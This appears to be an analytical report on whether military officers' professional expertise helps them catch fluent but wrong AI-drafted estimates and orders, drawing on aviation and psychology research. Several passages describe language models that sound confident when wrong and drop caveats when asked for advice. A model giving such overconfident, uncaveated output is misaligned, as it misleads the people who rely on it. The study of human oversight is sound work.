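# Whether professional expertise protects officers from fluent but wrong AI advice

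## What counts as protection, and how to measure it

Armed forces now use language models, AI systems that produce text, to draft estimates, orders and reports, and count on officers to find the mistakes before anyone acts on a draft. This assumes that a person who has spent a career learning how operations work will recognise bad advice about them, however well written it is. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on pilots, radiologists, doctors and West Point cadets, among others.

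Suppose a major on a brigade staff is checking a machine-written estimate, the staff's assessment of a situation and its options. The four-page estimate follows the standard format, uses every term correctly and names the right units. But it allows the reserve battalion fifty minutes to reach a river crossing when the move takes at least ninety. The text around that figure reads just like the text around the correct ones. If the major passes the estimate, the commander will plan around a reserve that arrives at least forty minutes late. Does her expertise make her more likely to stop the estimate, and if so, by how much and compared with whom?

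### What staffs use the models for, and why the errors look right

In the United States, personnel reach commercial models through GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon announced in December 2025 for a workforce of more than 3 million. The platform started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. The ChatGPT version is intended for document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. By September the platform had more than 2 million users in one week, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A staff officer's finished product is typically a paper, a course of action (a proposed way of carrying out the mission) or a decision brief, according to Canter (2026) in *Automating the Action Officer*. A language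 model can draft any of these. Much of the work is routine, but not all of it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report about a Chinese ship that led the US military to make plans to act.

Three captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described for the Modern War Institute at West Point how their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI at a training exercise in Louisiana. The staff used it to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, and to turn a planner's twenty-minute spoken walkthrough into a formatted draft order half an hour later. The officers devised the plan themselves. Even so, they found wrong unit designations in the output, reversed phase lines (the map lines units use to coordinate an advance), control measures that had convincing names but were not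 in the original order, and march times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains use the term "hidden confidence" for polished, correctly styled text that is false and carries no warning.

Language models' errors sound fluent and confident partly because of how developers train and grade the models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student facing a hard exam. If a blank answer scores nothing and a guess sometimes scores, guessing earns a better score on average, so training and grading favour a definite, plausible statement over an admission of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that under such rewards models learn to maximise the appearance of confidence and fluency, because that appearance correlates with reward.

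The way staffs phrase requests may make matters worse, because they nearly always ask for advice. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four high-performing models a set of statistical findings, each too weak to show that one thing caused another. Half the prompts asked for academic scrutiny and half for practical advice. The models held back from a causal claim in 92 to 100 per cent of the academic trials, depending on the model, but in only 7 to 18 per cent of the advisory ones. A one-line request to reconsider brought the caution back in 71 to 100 per cent of cases, so the models could produce the caveat but mostly left it out. Okumura's scenarios concerned the use of AI in organisations, so applying the result to military staffs is an inference.

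An officer also cannot judge one part of a draft by the quality of another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", excellent on some difficult tasks and poor on some simpler ones. Even if the terrain paragraph in the major's estimate is first-rate, she still knows little about the quality of the march table.

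### The vocabulary of error

A decision aid is any system that gives a person a recommendation they may accept or reject. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as the major would if she passed the fifty-minute march. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a model might list three supply shortfalls but leave out fuel, and nobody checks for others because the list seems complete. Any summary by a language model creates a risk of omission errors. An officer who reads a summary in place of the division's order has nothing on the desk that would reveal the gap, unlike a pilot, who can still check the instruments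 when an alarm stays silent.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting machine advice that is right or more accurate than their own judgment. Canter warns that staffs may distrust valid output or give in to automation bias under stress. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew reported a descending military aircraft, though its Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as bias against the automation, but by their own account the crew seem to have misread the display under extreme stress, which is a little different from distrusting it.

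Fluency is how easily a text reads, and it can make the text seem truer than it is. Okumura points out that a fluent explanation makes the advice it comes with more credible, and that a language model writes about every subject in the same voice. Human writers who don't know a subject well often get its terms slightly wrong or become vague. A reader who has learned to watch for those signs will find few of them in a model's draft.

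Doctrine is a military's published principles, terms and procedures for planning and fighting. Doctrinal familiarity is close knowledge of doctrine and of the standard forms of orders and estimates. It overlaps with knowing how to fight, but the two are separable. The major's estimate, for example, is faultless in its doctrine even though its reserve is late.

### Three things called expertise

Domain expertise is trained skill and knowledge in the subject the advice is about. That subject is usually much narrower than "military affairs". An artillery officer reading a plan for medical evacuation has some general military knowledge but may be close to a layman on medical evacuation itself.

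Years of service are not the same as skill, though they do bring exposure and rank. They are tempting to use as a proxy because they are easy to record. A colonel with twenty-five years in armoured units may never have calculated a bridging timetable, while a captain four years out of engineer school may have calculated dozens.

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. An officer can have a lot of it without domain expertise, or the reverse. More contact with a technology doesn't steadily improve people's judgment of it. Kahn and colleagues cite behavioural research in which people with no knowledge of a technology tended to fear and reject it, while people with a little familiarity tended to overrate it. An officer who has used a chatbot every day for six months but never studied its mistakes could well belong to the second group.

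A study's finding that "experts" do or don't resist bad advice applies only to the kind of expertise it measured, whether years of service, domain expertise or AI literacy. Measuring years of service does not test domain expertise, and a result about AI literacy provides little evidence about either.

### Check, notice, override

A reader stops a wrong recommendation only by getting through three steps. The officer has to check it, which means comparing it with something else: the map, the original order, a sum done by hand, or simply what she knows about battalions and roads. The check has to turn up the error. Then the officer has to override the machine, by correcting the draft or refusing it. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that a person notices and rejects, is the product of the three:

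catch rate = P(check) × P(notice, given a check) × P(override, given notice)

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) draws a similar but coarser distinction between monitoring, where a person detects the cues of a problem, and intervention, where the person has the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or change what the system does.

Some invented figures show how the product behaves.

| Reader (invented figures) | P(check) | P(notice, given a check) | P(override, given notice) | Catch rate |
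|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Careful expert | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Hurried expert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

The hurried expert is as skilled as the careful one. When he checks a draft, he is twice as likely as the novice to notice an error, and much more likely to act on it. He still catches fewer errors than the novice because he seldom checks. With these figures, an expert has to check about 27 per cent of the wrong drafts to match the novice. Checking half the drafts at his present skill would raise the hurried expert's catch rate from 0.14 to 0.36, while noticing and overriding every error in the drafts he already checks would raise it only to 0.20.

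P(check) must be the rate at which officers check *wrong* drafts, which may be lower than the rate for drafts in general. If officers check whatever looks careless, they will tend to let fluent errors through. There is also no reason to expect the three terms to change together as officers gain experience. A plausible guess is that domain expertise mainly raises the chance of noticing an error, AI literacy mainly affects whether and where officers check, and rank and years of service make it easier to overrule a draft that everyone else in the room has accepted. Experience could also lower P(check) if it makes officers busier or more sure of themselves. The formula can't settle these questions, but it shows which quantities a study would have to measure.

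There is some evidence that each step can fail separately. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes work by researchers at Wharton, the business school, in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results. Noticing might suffer too. In the same article, Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warns that the models' linear style of reasoning could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that picks out rare exceptions. He offers no measurement of this effect in the article.

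People can notice an error in AI advice and still fail to override it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team took its first plan from a language model. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the team saw the flaw, but one member still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and this is one remark in one game, but it is enough to show that such failures can happen. The Wharton researchers also found that some users followed the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong.

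The brigade in Louisiana appears to have succeeded at all three steps. Its section chiefs caught the reversed phase lines and the bad march times because, according to the captains' Modern War Institute article, they refused to treat AI output as validated. But nobody knows how many errors they missed in the finished orders, so we can't calculate a catch rate from the exercise. To measure one, an experimenter has to plant errors and count how many the officers catch.

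### Why the catch rate alone misleads

An officer who rejects everything the machine produces has a catch rate of 100 per cent, but he is useless as a checker because he also rejects every correct recommendation. Something similar happened when student planning teams at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in several exercises. According to War on the Rocks, group dynamics or expertise sometimes led the teams to set the tool aside.

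What one wants from a checker is discrimination, the ability to reject wrong advice while accepting right advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, supplies the standard measure, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The formula assumes that every piece of advice raises some suspicion in the reader, and that wrong advice raises more on average. Suspicion of right advice and suspicion of wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres. A person who rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice and 20 per cent of right advice scores 0.84 + 0.84 =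 1.68. Another who rejects 80 per cent of wrong advice and 60 per cent of right advice scores 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. Both catch the same share of wrong advice, but the second person does so mostly by being suspicious of advice in general.

The theory measures suspicion separately, using the criterion, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values. The criterion is 0 for the first person and −0.55 for the second, and a more negative value means a greater readiness to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose experiments used language models as the overseers, points out that accuracy can change because a judge sees the difference better or because the judge has become more suspicious, and a single accuracy score doesn't show which. Training officers to "be sceptical of AI" might make them more suspicious without helping them see the difference.

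Overall accuracy can also hide whether a person is able to tell good advice from bad. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a person who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones handles 80 correctly (16 + 64). A person who accepts all 100 without reading them also handles 80 correctly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that research on AI assistance often reports performance and agreement with the AI, and so misses any shift in how much evidence people demand.

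How suspicious an officer should be depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule that an officer should reject a statement when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than a threshold ratio. The threshold is the odds that a statement is right, multiplied by the stakes when it is right and divided by the stakes when it is wrong, where the stakes are the difference in outcome between handling the statement well and handling it badly. If one statement in twenty is wrong, the odds are 19 to 1. For a routine memo with equal stakes on both sides, the threshold is therefore 19, and the officer should demand strong evidence before changing anything. If the stakes on a wrong statement are a hundred times greater, as they might be in an order for artillery fire, the threshold falls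 to 0.19, and the officer should stop the draft even when what she sees is up to five times more likely in a sound draft than in a wrong one. Heavy suspicion is sometimes correct, so a finding that experienced officers reject more advice does not by itself show whether their judgment is better or worse.

Experiments tend to plant too few errors to estimate d′ precisely. Someone who catches three out of three has an infinite z-value. The usual correction adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, which turns 3/3 into 3.5/4, or 87.5 per cent, but scores based on so few cases are still rough. d′ also doesn't replace the catch rate. Suppose the hurried expert wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound advice he checks, and the novice 15 per cent. If we include the advice they never checked, the expert's d′ is about 1.26 and the novice's about 0.30. The expert discriminates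 far better but lets more errors through, which matters at least as much to the commander who receives the plan.

### Better than a novice, or unaffected

Expertise can "protect" officers in two senses. Relative protection means that experts do better than novices when the AI is wrong. Full protection means that experts perform as well with wrong advice as they would with no advice. Reports of experiments often conflate the two, describing experts as safe when the results show only that they were less susceptible than novices.

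Another invented example shows how final accuracy and the loss from wrong advice can lead to different conclusions. Novices get 60 per cent of cases right alone and 35 per cent when a machine gives them wrong advice. Experts get 85 per cent alone and 70 per cent with wrong advice. The experts have relative protection on both measures, because they end up higher and lose 15 points against the novices' 25. They do not have full protection, because they still lose accuracy. If the experts instead fell to 55 per cent, they would still beat the novices by 20 points and could still be reported as doing better, but the wrong advice would have hurt them more, with a loss of 30 points against 25.

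The catch rates in the table above show the same gap. The careful expert catches nearly twice as many errors as the novice but still lets 64 of every 100 through. Whether that is good enough depends on what the drafts are for, not on how the expert compares with the novice.

The literature on automation gives reason to expect that expertise will provide relative protection more often than full protection. Drawing on aviation, where users are highly trained and closely monitored, Kahn and colleagues conclude that even the most experienced and knowledgeable users can over-rely on a badly designed system. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a human in front of a military system creates a false sense of security. Neither work measures how officers respond to wrong advice from a language model.

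An experiment to measure protection would need cases with wrong advice, right advice and no advice. The cases with right advice show whether an officer who seems careful can tell right advice from wrong or just rejects all of it. The cases with no advice provide the baseline for full protection. Without them, comparing experts with novices can show only relative protection.

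## When experience produces sound judgment

Psychologists have a theory of when experience makes a person's judgment reliable, and it predicts that an officer's experience will catch some kinds of error much better than others. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is its best-known statement. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, while Kahneman had run experiments in which people's intuitions, including those of professionals, were often wrong. They expected to disagree about when experience leads to reliable judgment, but reported that they mostly agreed.

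They define an intuition as a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a memory that contains the answer. This works only if the environment is regular enough that particular cues go with particular outcomes, which they call high validity. The person must also have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced fire commander has seen many fires, and a burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. Decades of trading teach a trader little about where a share price will go next, because the price gives the public no such sign.

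A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker because in both, the better move reliably improves the odds even though it often fails. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. They describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. A staff whose exercises are scripted so that every plan succeeds would similarly see its judgment confirmed whether or not it was sound.

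### Commanders who take the first workable option

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who have too little time to list options and weigh them. The commanders usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two at most. A commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, which brought a plausible action to mind. He then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work in this building. He gave the order if it would, tried to fix any flaw he found, and moved on to another option only when he couldn't. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making, and researchers have since found it in military command and control.

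One argument for trusting experienced officers to catch bad plans is that they can run through a plan in their heads. An officer who has moved battalions along bad roads doesn't need to check a march table line by line. When the major from the previous section considers the fifty-minute march to the river, she pictures the column bunching up at a narrow bridge, and fifty minutes seems wrong to her. Klein counts noticing that a situation is abnormal as one of the marks of real expertise. Kahneman and Klein cite neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive.

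But the fire commanders thought of their own options. When a language model writes the draft, it supplies the first option, and the officer does only the mental run-through. That may be enough. Kahneman and Klein observe that chess grandmasters can see the merit of a star player's move once someone leads them through it, even when they could not have found it themselves. But catching a bad move in a plausible line of play is a different task, and a commander who is used to taking the first workable option may take the model's if it looks workable. The run-through also has to be detailed enough. If the major pictures only "reserve moves, reserve crosses", the plan seems to work and she doesn't notice the missing forty minutes.

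When researchers first asked the nurses how they knew that an infant was ill, the nurses couldn't say. The researchers needed structured interviews about particular cases to identify the cues. An officer may likewise feel that a paragraph is wrong without being able to explain why. If the AI has given a page of written reasons, she may not override the error even though she noticed it.

Klein's "premortem" might help with both problems. Members of a planning team imagine that their plan has failed, and each spends two minutes writing down why. The exercise makes people look for specific ways the plan could fail, and it lets junior officers voice doubts.

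### Where intelligence analysts fall

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they were studying different ones. Decision researchers looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive researchers looked mainly at fields such as physics. His review found real expertise in several groups, including livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and photo interpreters. It found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts generally did well when they judged things rather than behaviour, when what they judged stayed stable, and when the same problem recurred and they got feedback.

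Military staffs do jobs from both lists. A photo interpreter studies an object that doesn't change while he looks at it, and someone may later find out what it was. A personnel selector has to predict what a person will do. Kahneman did this as a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, assessing candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could predict how each one would turn out. Reports from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain when he made them.

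Later evidence on intelligence analysts is more favourable than Shanteau's assessment. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit had made over about six years, each with a numerical probability, and had subject experts establish what happened. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't. Giving the same answer every time would have been right in about 60 per cent of cases at best, since the variance in the outcomes implies that either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the forecast events happened. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, scoring 0.951 against 0.909 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The analysts were,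 if anything, underconfident in their forecasts.

This strong result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that analysts have no skill. It doesn't show that experience created the skill, because an agency may promote its better forecasters. The forecasts also looked ahead about a year at most, so the result doesn't cover the long-range political forecasts that Kahneman and Klein call effectively impossible. Two other sources also suggest that analysts have some skill. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments in which British analysts showed little confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Johnston, in *Reducing Analytic Error*, holds that experts beat novices at recognising patterns and solving problems, but that specialisation itself makes their forecasts unreliable. Analysts probably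 belong on both of Shanteau's lists, as nurses, physicians and auditors do.

### An officer's tasks, one at a time

Kahneman and Klein call such mixed records "fractionated expertise" and think they are typical. An auditor may be expert in accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. So it makes little sense to ask whether a major has good military judgment in general. The table applies the two conditions to some of the tasks covered by a staff's drafts, with gradings inferred from the theory rather than measured in officers.

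| Task | When the officer learns the result | Practice | Protection to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting artillery fire | Within minutes | Very frequent in training | Strong |
| Estimating march times | The same day | Frequent | Strong for familiar units and terrain |
| Estimating fuel and ammunition use | Within days | Frequent, but mostly at peacetime rates | Fair, weaker for a major war |
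| Judging enemy intent | Late, if ever | Occasional, against someone trying to deceive | Weak |
| Designing a campaign | After months or years | Perhaps once or twice in a career | Very weak |

The lower rows are consistent with classing warfare as a high-validity environment. Successful campaigns may well follow regular patterns, but few officers fight enough campaigns to learn them. A training centre can supply some of the missing practice. After an exercise, the opposing commander can tell the staff what he intended, which real enemies rarely do. However, part of what the staff learn this way is how that particular commander thinks.

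According to the theory, the major's experience should help her judge the march table, because road moves are regular and she has seen many of them. If she checks the fifty minutes, she should notice that something is off. But her twenty years of service may have taught her very little about how to judge the claim, two paragraphs later, that the enemy will not defend the far bank. That claim could do more damage than the late reserve.

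An officer is also unlikely to be able to tell her skilled intuitions from the rest, because according to Kahneman and Klein they feel the same, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. But they note that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who work with standard methods and clear feedback, typically refuse to give opinions on matters outside their competence. A logistics officer might therefore say that she can't assess a paragraph on enemy intent, where a more general officer would approve it.

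Weak intuition is not enough reason for an officer to defer to a language model, which has no record of feedback on judgments about enemy intent that would justify trusting it instead. Algorithms tend to beat people in low-validity settings, mostly because they apply weak cues consistently. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mechanical prediction was better in 63, no different in 65 and worse in 8. But most of these studies tested formulas in medicine and clinical psychology, where there are many similar past cases and a clear outcome to check against, and campaign planning lacks both.

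### A draft that agrees with itself

Even the march table may not require the skill that the major acquired on the road. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who studies cockpits, distinguishes two standards for a judgment: correspondence, or whether it matches the world, and coherence, or whether the data behind it agree with one another. Early airmail pilots relied on correspondence, looking out of the window and often following the railway tracks. A modern airline pilot spends most of the flight working with displays, and many of the worst errors come from missing one setting that doesn't fit the others. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that intuition works badly for this kind of task because people have to compare numbers and modes step by step.

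Mosier's main example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33", which looked right on the display. But the aircraft was in a different mode, where that entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and they flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport. Mosier adds that intuition often produces small errors, while analysis is usually exact but occasionally produces very large ones.

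Mosier includes text among the things that call for analysis. An officer reading a draft sees only words and figures, not the road or the column of vehicles. To catch the wrong fifty-minute figure by analysis, the major has to compare it with the distance given elsewhere and the speed in the unit's standing procedures. Experience may even hinder this. Mosier warns of "false coherence", in which experts see what they expect to see. In simulator studies, some pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that the displays had never shown.

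Her argument needs one change to apply to language models. Cockpit instruments are so reliable that when they all agree, the pilot can normally trust them. A language model's draft can be consistent throughout and still be false. If the model assumes too high a road speed, it may use that speed in the timetable, the fuel estimate and the hour of the attack, and an officer who compares these with one another will find no conflict. The officer has to compare the draft with something outside it, such as the map or the original order. The draft's consistency may also reassure the officer more than it should. Kahneman and Klein report that people's confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than on how good it is.

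### Experience and the wording of a choice

Experience has looked helpful in some tasks and useless in others, and some evidence suggests it can make one kind of error worse. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) gave intelligence agents, students and other adults 30 problems designed to reveal framing effects, which are changes in people's choices when only the wording changes. In a standard problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other offers a choice between 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but people tend to take the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

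The intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices, with the other adults in between. *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students* (Jarrett, 2013) reported a sample of 36 agency staff, 63 students and 54 other adults. About 28 of the 36 staff were special agents, and the rest were officers or administrators. The agents averaged seven years with the agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments*.

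Valerie Reyna, who led the study, explains the result with fuzzy-trace theory. People take in the exact details of a problem and its gist, and they rely more on the gist as they gain experience. The gist of the first version is "save some people, or perhaps save none", which favours the certain option. The gist of the second is "some people die, or perhaps nobody does", which favours the gamble. A further experiment supported this explanation. When the researchers changed the task in a way the theory suggested, the students looked as biased as the agents.

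The sample was only thirty-six volunteers from one unnamed agency, and they differed from the students in more than experience. A later and larger study, *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025), compared 259 certified public accountants, who averaged eleven years of practice, with 648 students. The accountants' framing effects were about as large as the students', and they were no smaller on business problems than on the disease problem. Experience therefore didn't protect the accountants, even in their own field, but it didn't make them more susceptible to framing either. Some scholars deny that the two versions of a problem are equivalent, since readers may draw different inferences from the wording. Reyna and her colleagues answer that people who do read them as equivalent still show the effect.

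Nobody in either study received advice from a machine. The results are still relevant to officers, because a language model that drafts a decision brief also determines its wording. The same course of action may look better described as one that "preserves two of three companies" than as one that "loses a company", and on this evidence a colonel can't count on experience to correct for the wording. If experience does make readers rely more on the gist, it could also lead an expert to take in "the reserve arrives in time" and overlook the fifty minutes.

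### Skill that officers stop practising

If officers acquire skill through practice with feedback, they may lose it when a machine takes over the practice. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

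That is a drop of about a fifth in a few months, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI, so differences between the patients in the two periods or changes in the doctors' workload could have contributed. The drop could also reflect relaxed attention rather than lost skill, and attention might return quickly once the doctors knew they were working without the AI. For the catch rate, the study suggests that routine use of AI could lower an expert's chance of noticing a problem unaided. It did not test what the doctors did when the AI was wrong.

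The work on officers so far is mainly argument rather than evidence. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see the decisive point. They argue that commanders develop this ability through education, operational experience and repeated independent judgment, so a commander who keeps accepting an algorithm's recommendations gets less of that practice, and a young officer who starts out with such a system may never get enough. They want military academies to make officers write out their reasoning so it can be audited, to train them to challenge a system's output, and to keep methods that work without AI.

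The worry about young officers fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition well. Their first condition is harder to meet, because commanders get little feedback on their judgment of a campaign's decisive point. Some of what a commander experiences as *coup d'œil* may be confidence rather than skill, and AI would have less to erode there. The risk looks more serious for march times, fuel and fire planning, where officers do acquire real skill and staffs are most likely to hand routine work to a machine. The risk depends largely on which part of the work they hand over. The brigade in Louisiana devised its own plan and used the model to format the order, which leaves most of the practice in place. A captain who receives finished march tables every day and never has to work one out will be much less able to check them.

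## Experiments with pilots

Airline crews have worked for decades with machines that give them finished answers, so aviation is a good field in which to study what skilled people do when such an answer is wrong. Pilots train intensively and may die from their own mistakes, so if professional skill protects anyone from bad machine advice, it should protect them.

Most of the evidence here comes from two research groups that NASA funded in the 1990s. One group studied how people respond to alerts, the short messages in which a cockpit computer reports a problem or tells the crew to do something. The other studied how pilots respond to a complete computer-generated flight plan, which is much closer to what a staff officer reads.

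### Alerts in the cockpit

In the best-known experiment on alerts, reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios where the automation sometimes failed. The participants were pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. Some failures created opportunities for omission errors, and others for commission errors.

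The researchers also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect. When they went back through the data, though, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and made fewer errors.

Armed forces put a lot of weight on accountability, and an officer who signs an estimate answers for it. This evidence suggests that signing may do little by itself to make the officer check the advice, but there are two reasons for caution. Airline pilots already answer for every flight, so an experimenter may not have been able to make them feel much more responsible. Also, the link between felt accountability and checking is only a correlation. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may both check more and describe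 themselves as accountable.

Mosier and colleagues also found what psychologists call phantom memory. Pilots describing how they had reached a decision were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared.

Phantom memory makes it hard to find out afterwards what went wrong. If a commander asks the major whether she compared the march table with the division's order, she may sincerely answer that she did, and that the two agreed, when she never looked. Phantom memory also interferes with the feedback that skill depends on, because a person who remembers having good evidence for a bad decision will probably blame bad luck. Anyone measuring how often officers check a draft should therefore record what the officers open and look at, and not rely on asking them.

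### Would a second person or a warning help?

Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked on the pilot study, ran related experiments with students that show more clearly how alerts change what people notice. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates played a simplified flying game. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and the map never did.

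The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without an aid missed 3 per cent of those six, while students with the aid missed between 35 and 41 per cent, depending on which of Skitka's figures one uses. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. Students with the aid followed about four of these six instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

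Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. They relied on it even though they underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94 per cent. The students who made the most errors tended to agree afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility, which fits the pilots' results on accountability.

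In a second experiment, Skitka tested some remedies on 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Participants missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two partners each missed 31 per cent independently, together they would miss only about 10 per cent, so the partners were evidently not working independently. One reason may be that the "co-pilot" also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. This makes the test a little unfair to second readers but realistic for a busy staff, where they usually have other work too. Skitka reports that a parallel study of professional two-pilot crews also found automation bias, although it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

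Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages had no effect, and neither did telling students that they *must* check every message. Students obeyed fewer wrong messages after training that explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and described the two kinds of error. They obeyed 2.6 of the six wrong messages on average, compared with 3.8 for students given the ordinary instructions. The training did not reduce omission errors.

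Skitka does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a wrong message gives a person something to check at a particular moment, while silence does not. When the aid stays silent, the only defence is to keep watching everything, which is tiring and is the work the aid was supposed to take over. The training amounts to a small dose of AI literacy. It helped, but the trained students still obeyed 43 per cent of the wrong messages. Skitka counted only these two kinds of error, so part of the training's effect may have been to make the students more suspicious of all messages, including the correct ones.

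### Flight plans drawn up by a computer

A staff estimate sets out a whole plan, unlike an alert, which contains a single claim. Its closest parallel in aviation is en-route planning, in which a crew changes its route during the flight because of a storm, traffic or a sick passenger. The crew has many possible routes, must trade off safety, fuel and time, and relies on a forecast that may be wrong.

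Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four such problems on a purpose-built planning program. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots used each of the program's three versions. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on the map point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. The on-request version added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared.

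The design is unusually informative because it includes right advice, wrong advice and no advice. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in the second and fourth problems, a route that went round the storm on the same side. The sketching group never saw a suggestion, so its figures show what pilots did unaided.

| Problem | The computer's suggestion | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
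|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Good | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Debatable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The automatic suggestion helped in the second problem. Four of the ten pilots who sketched routes without it flew south of the storm into a headwind, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. Everyone who saw the suggestion went north.

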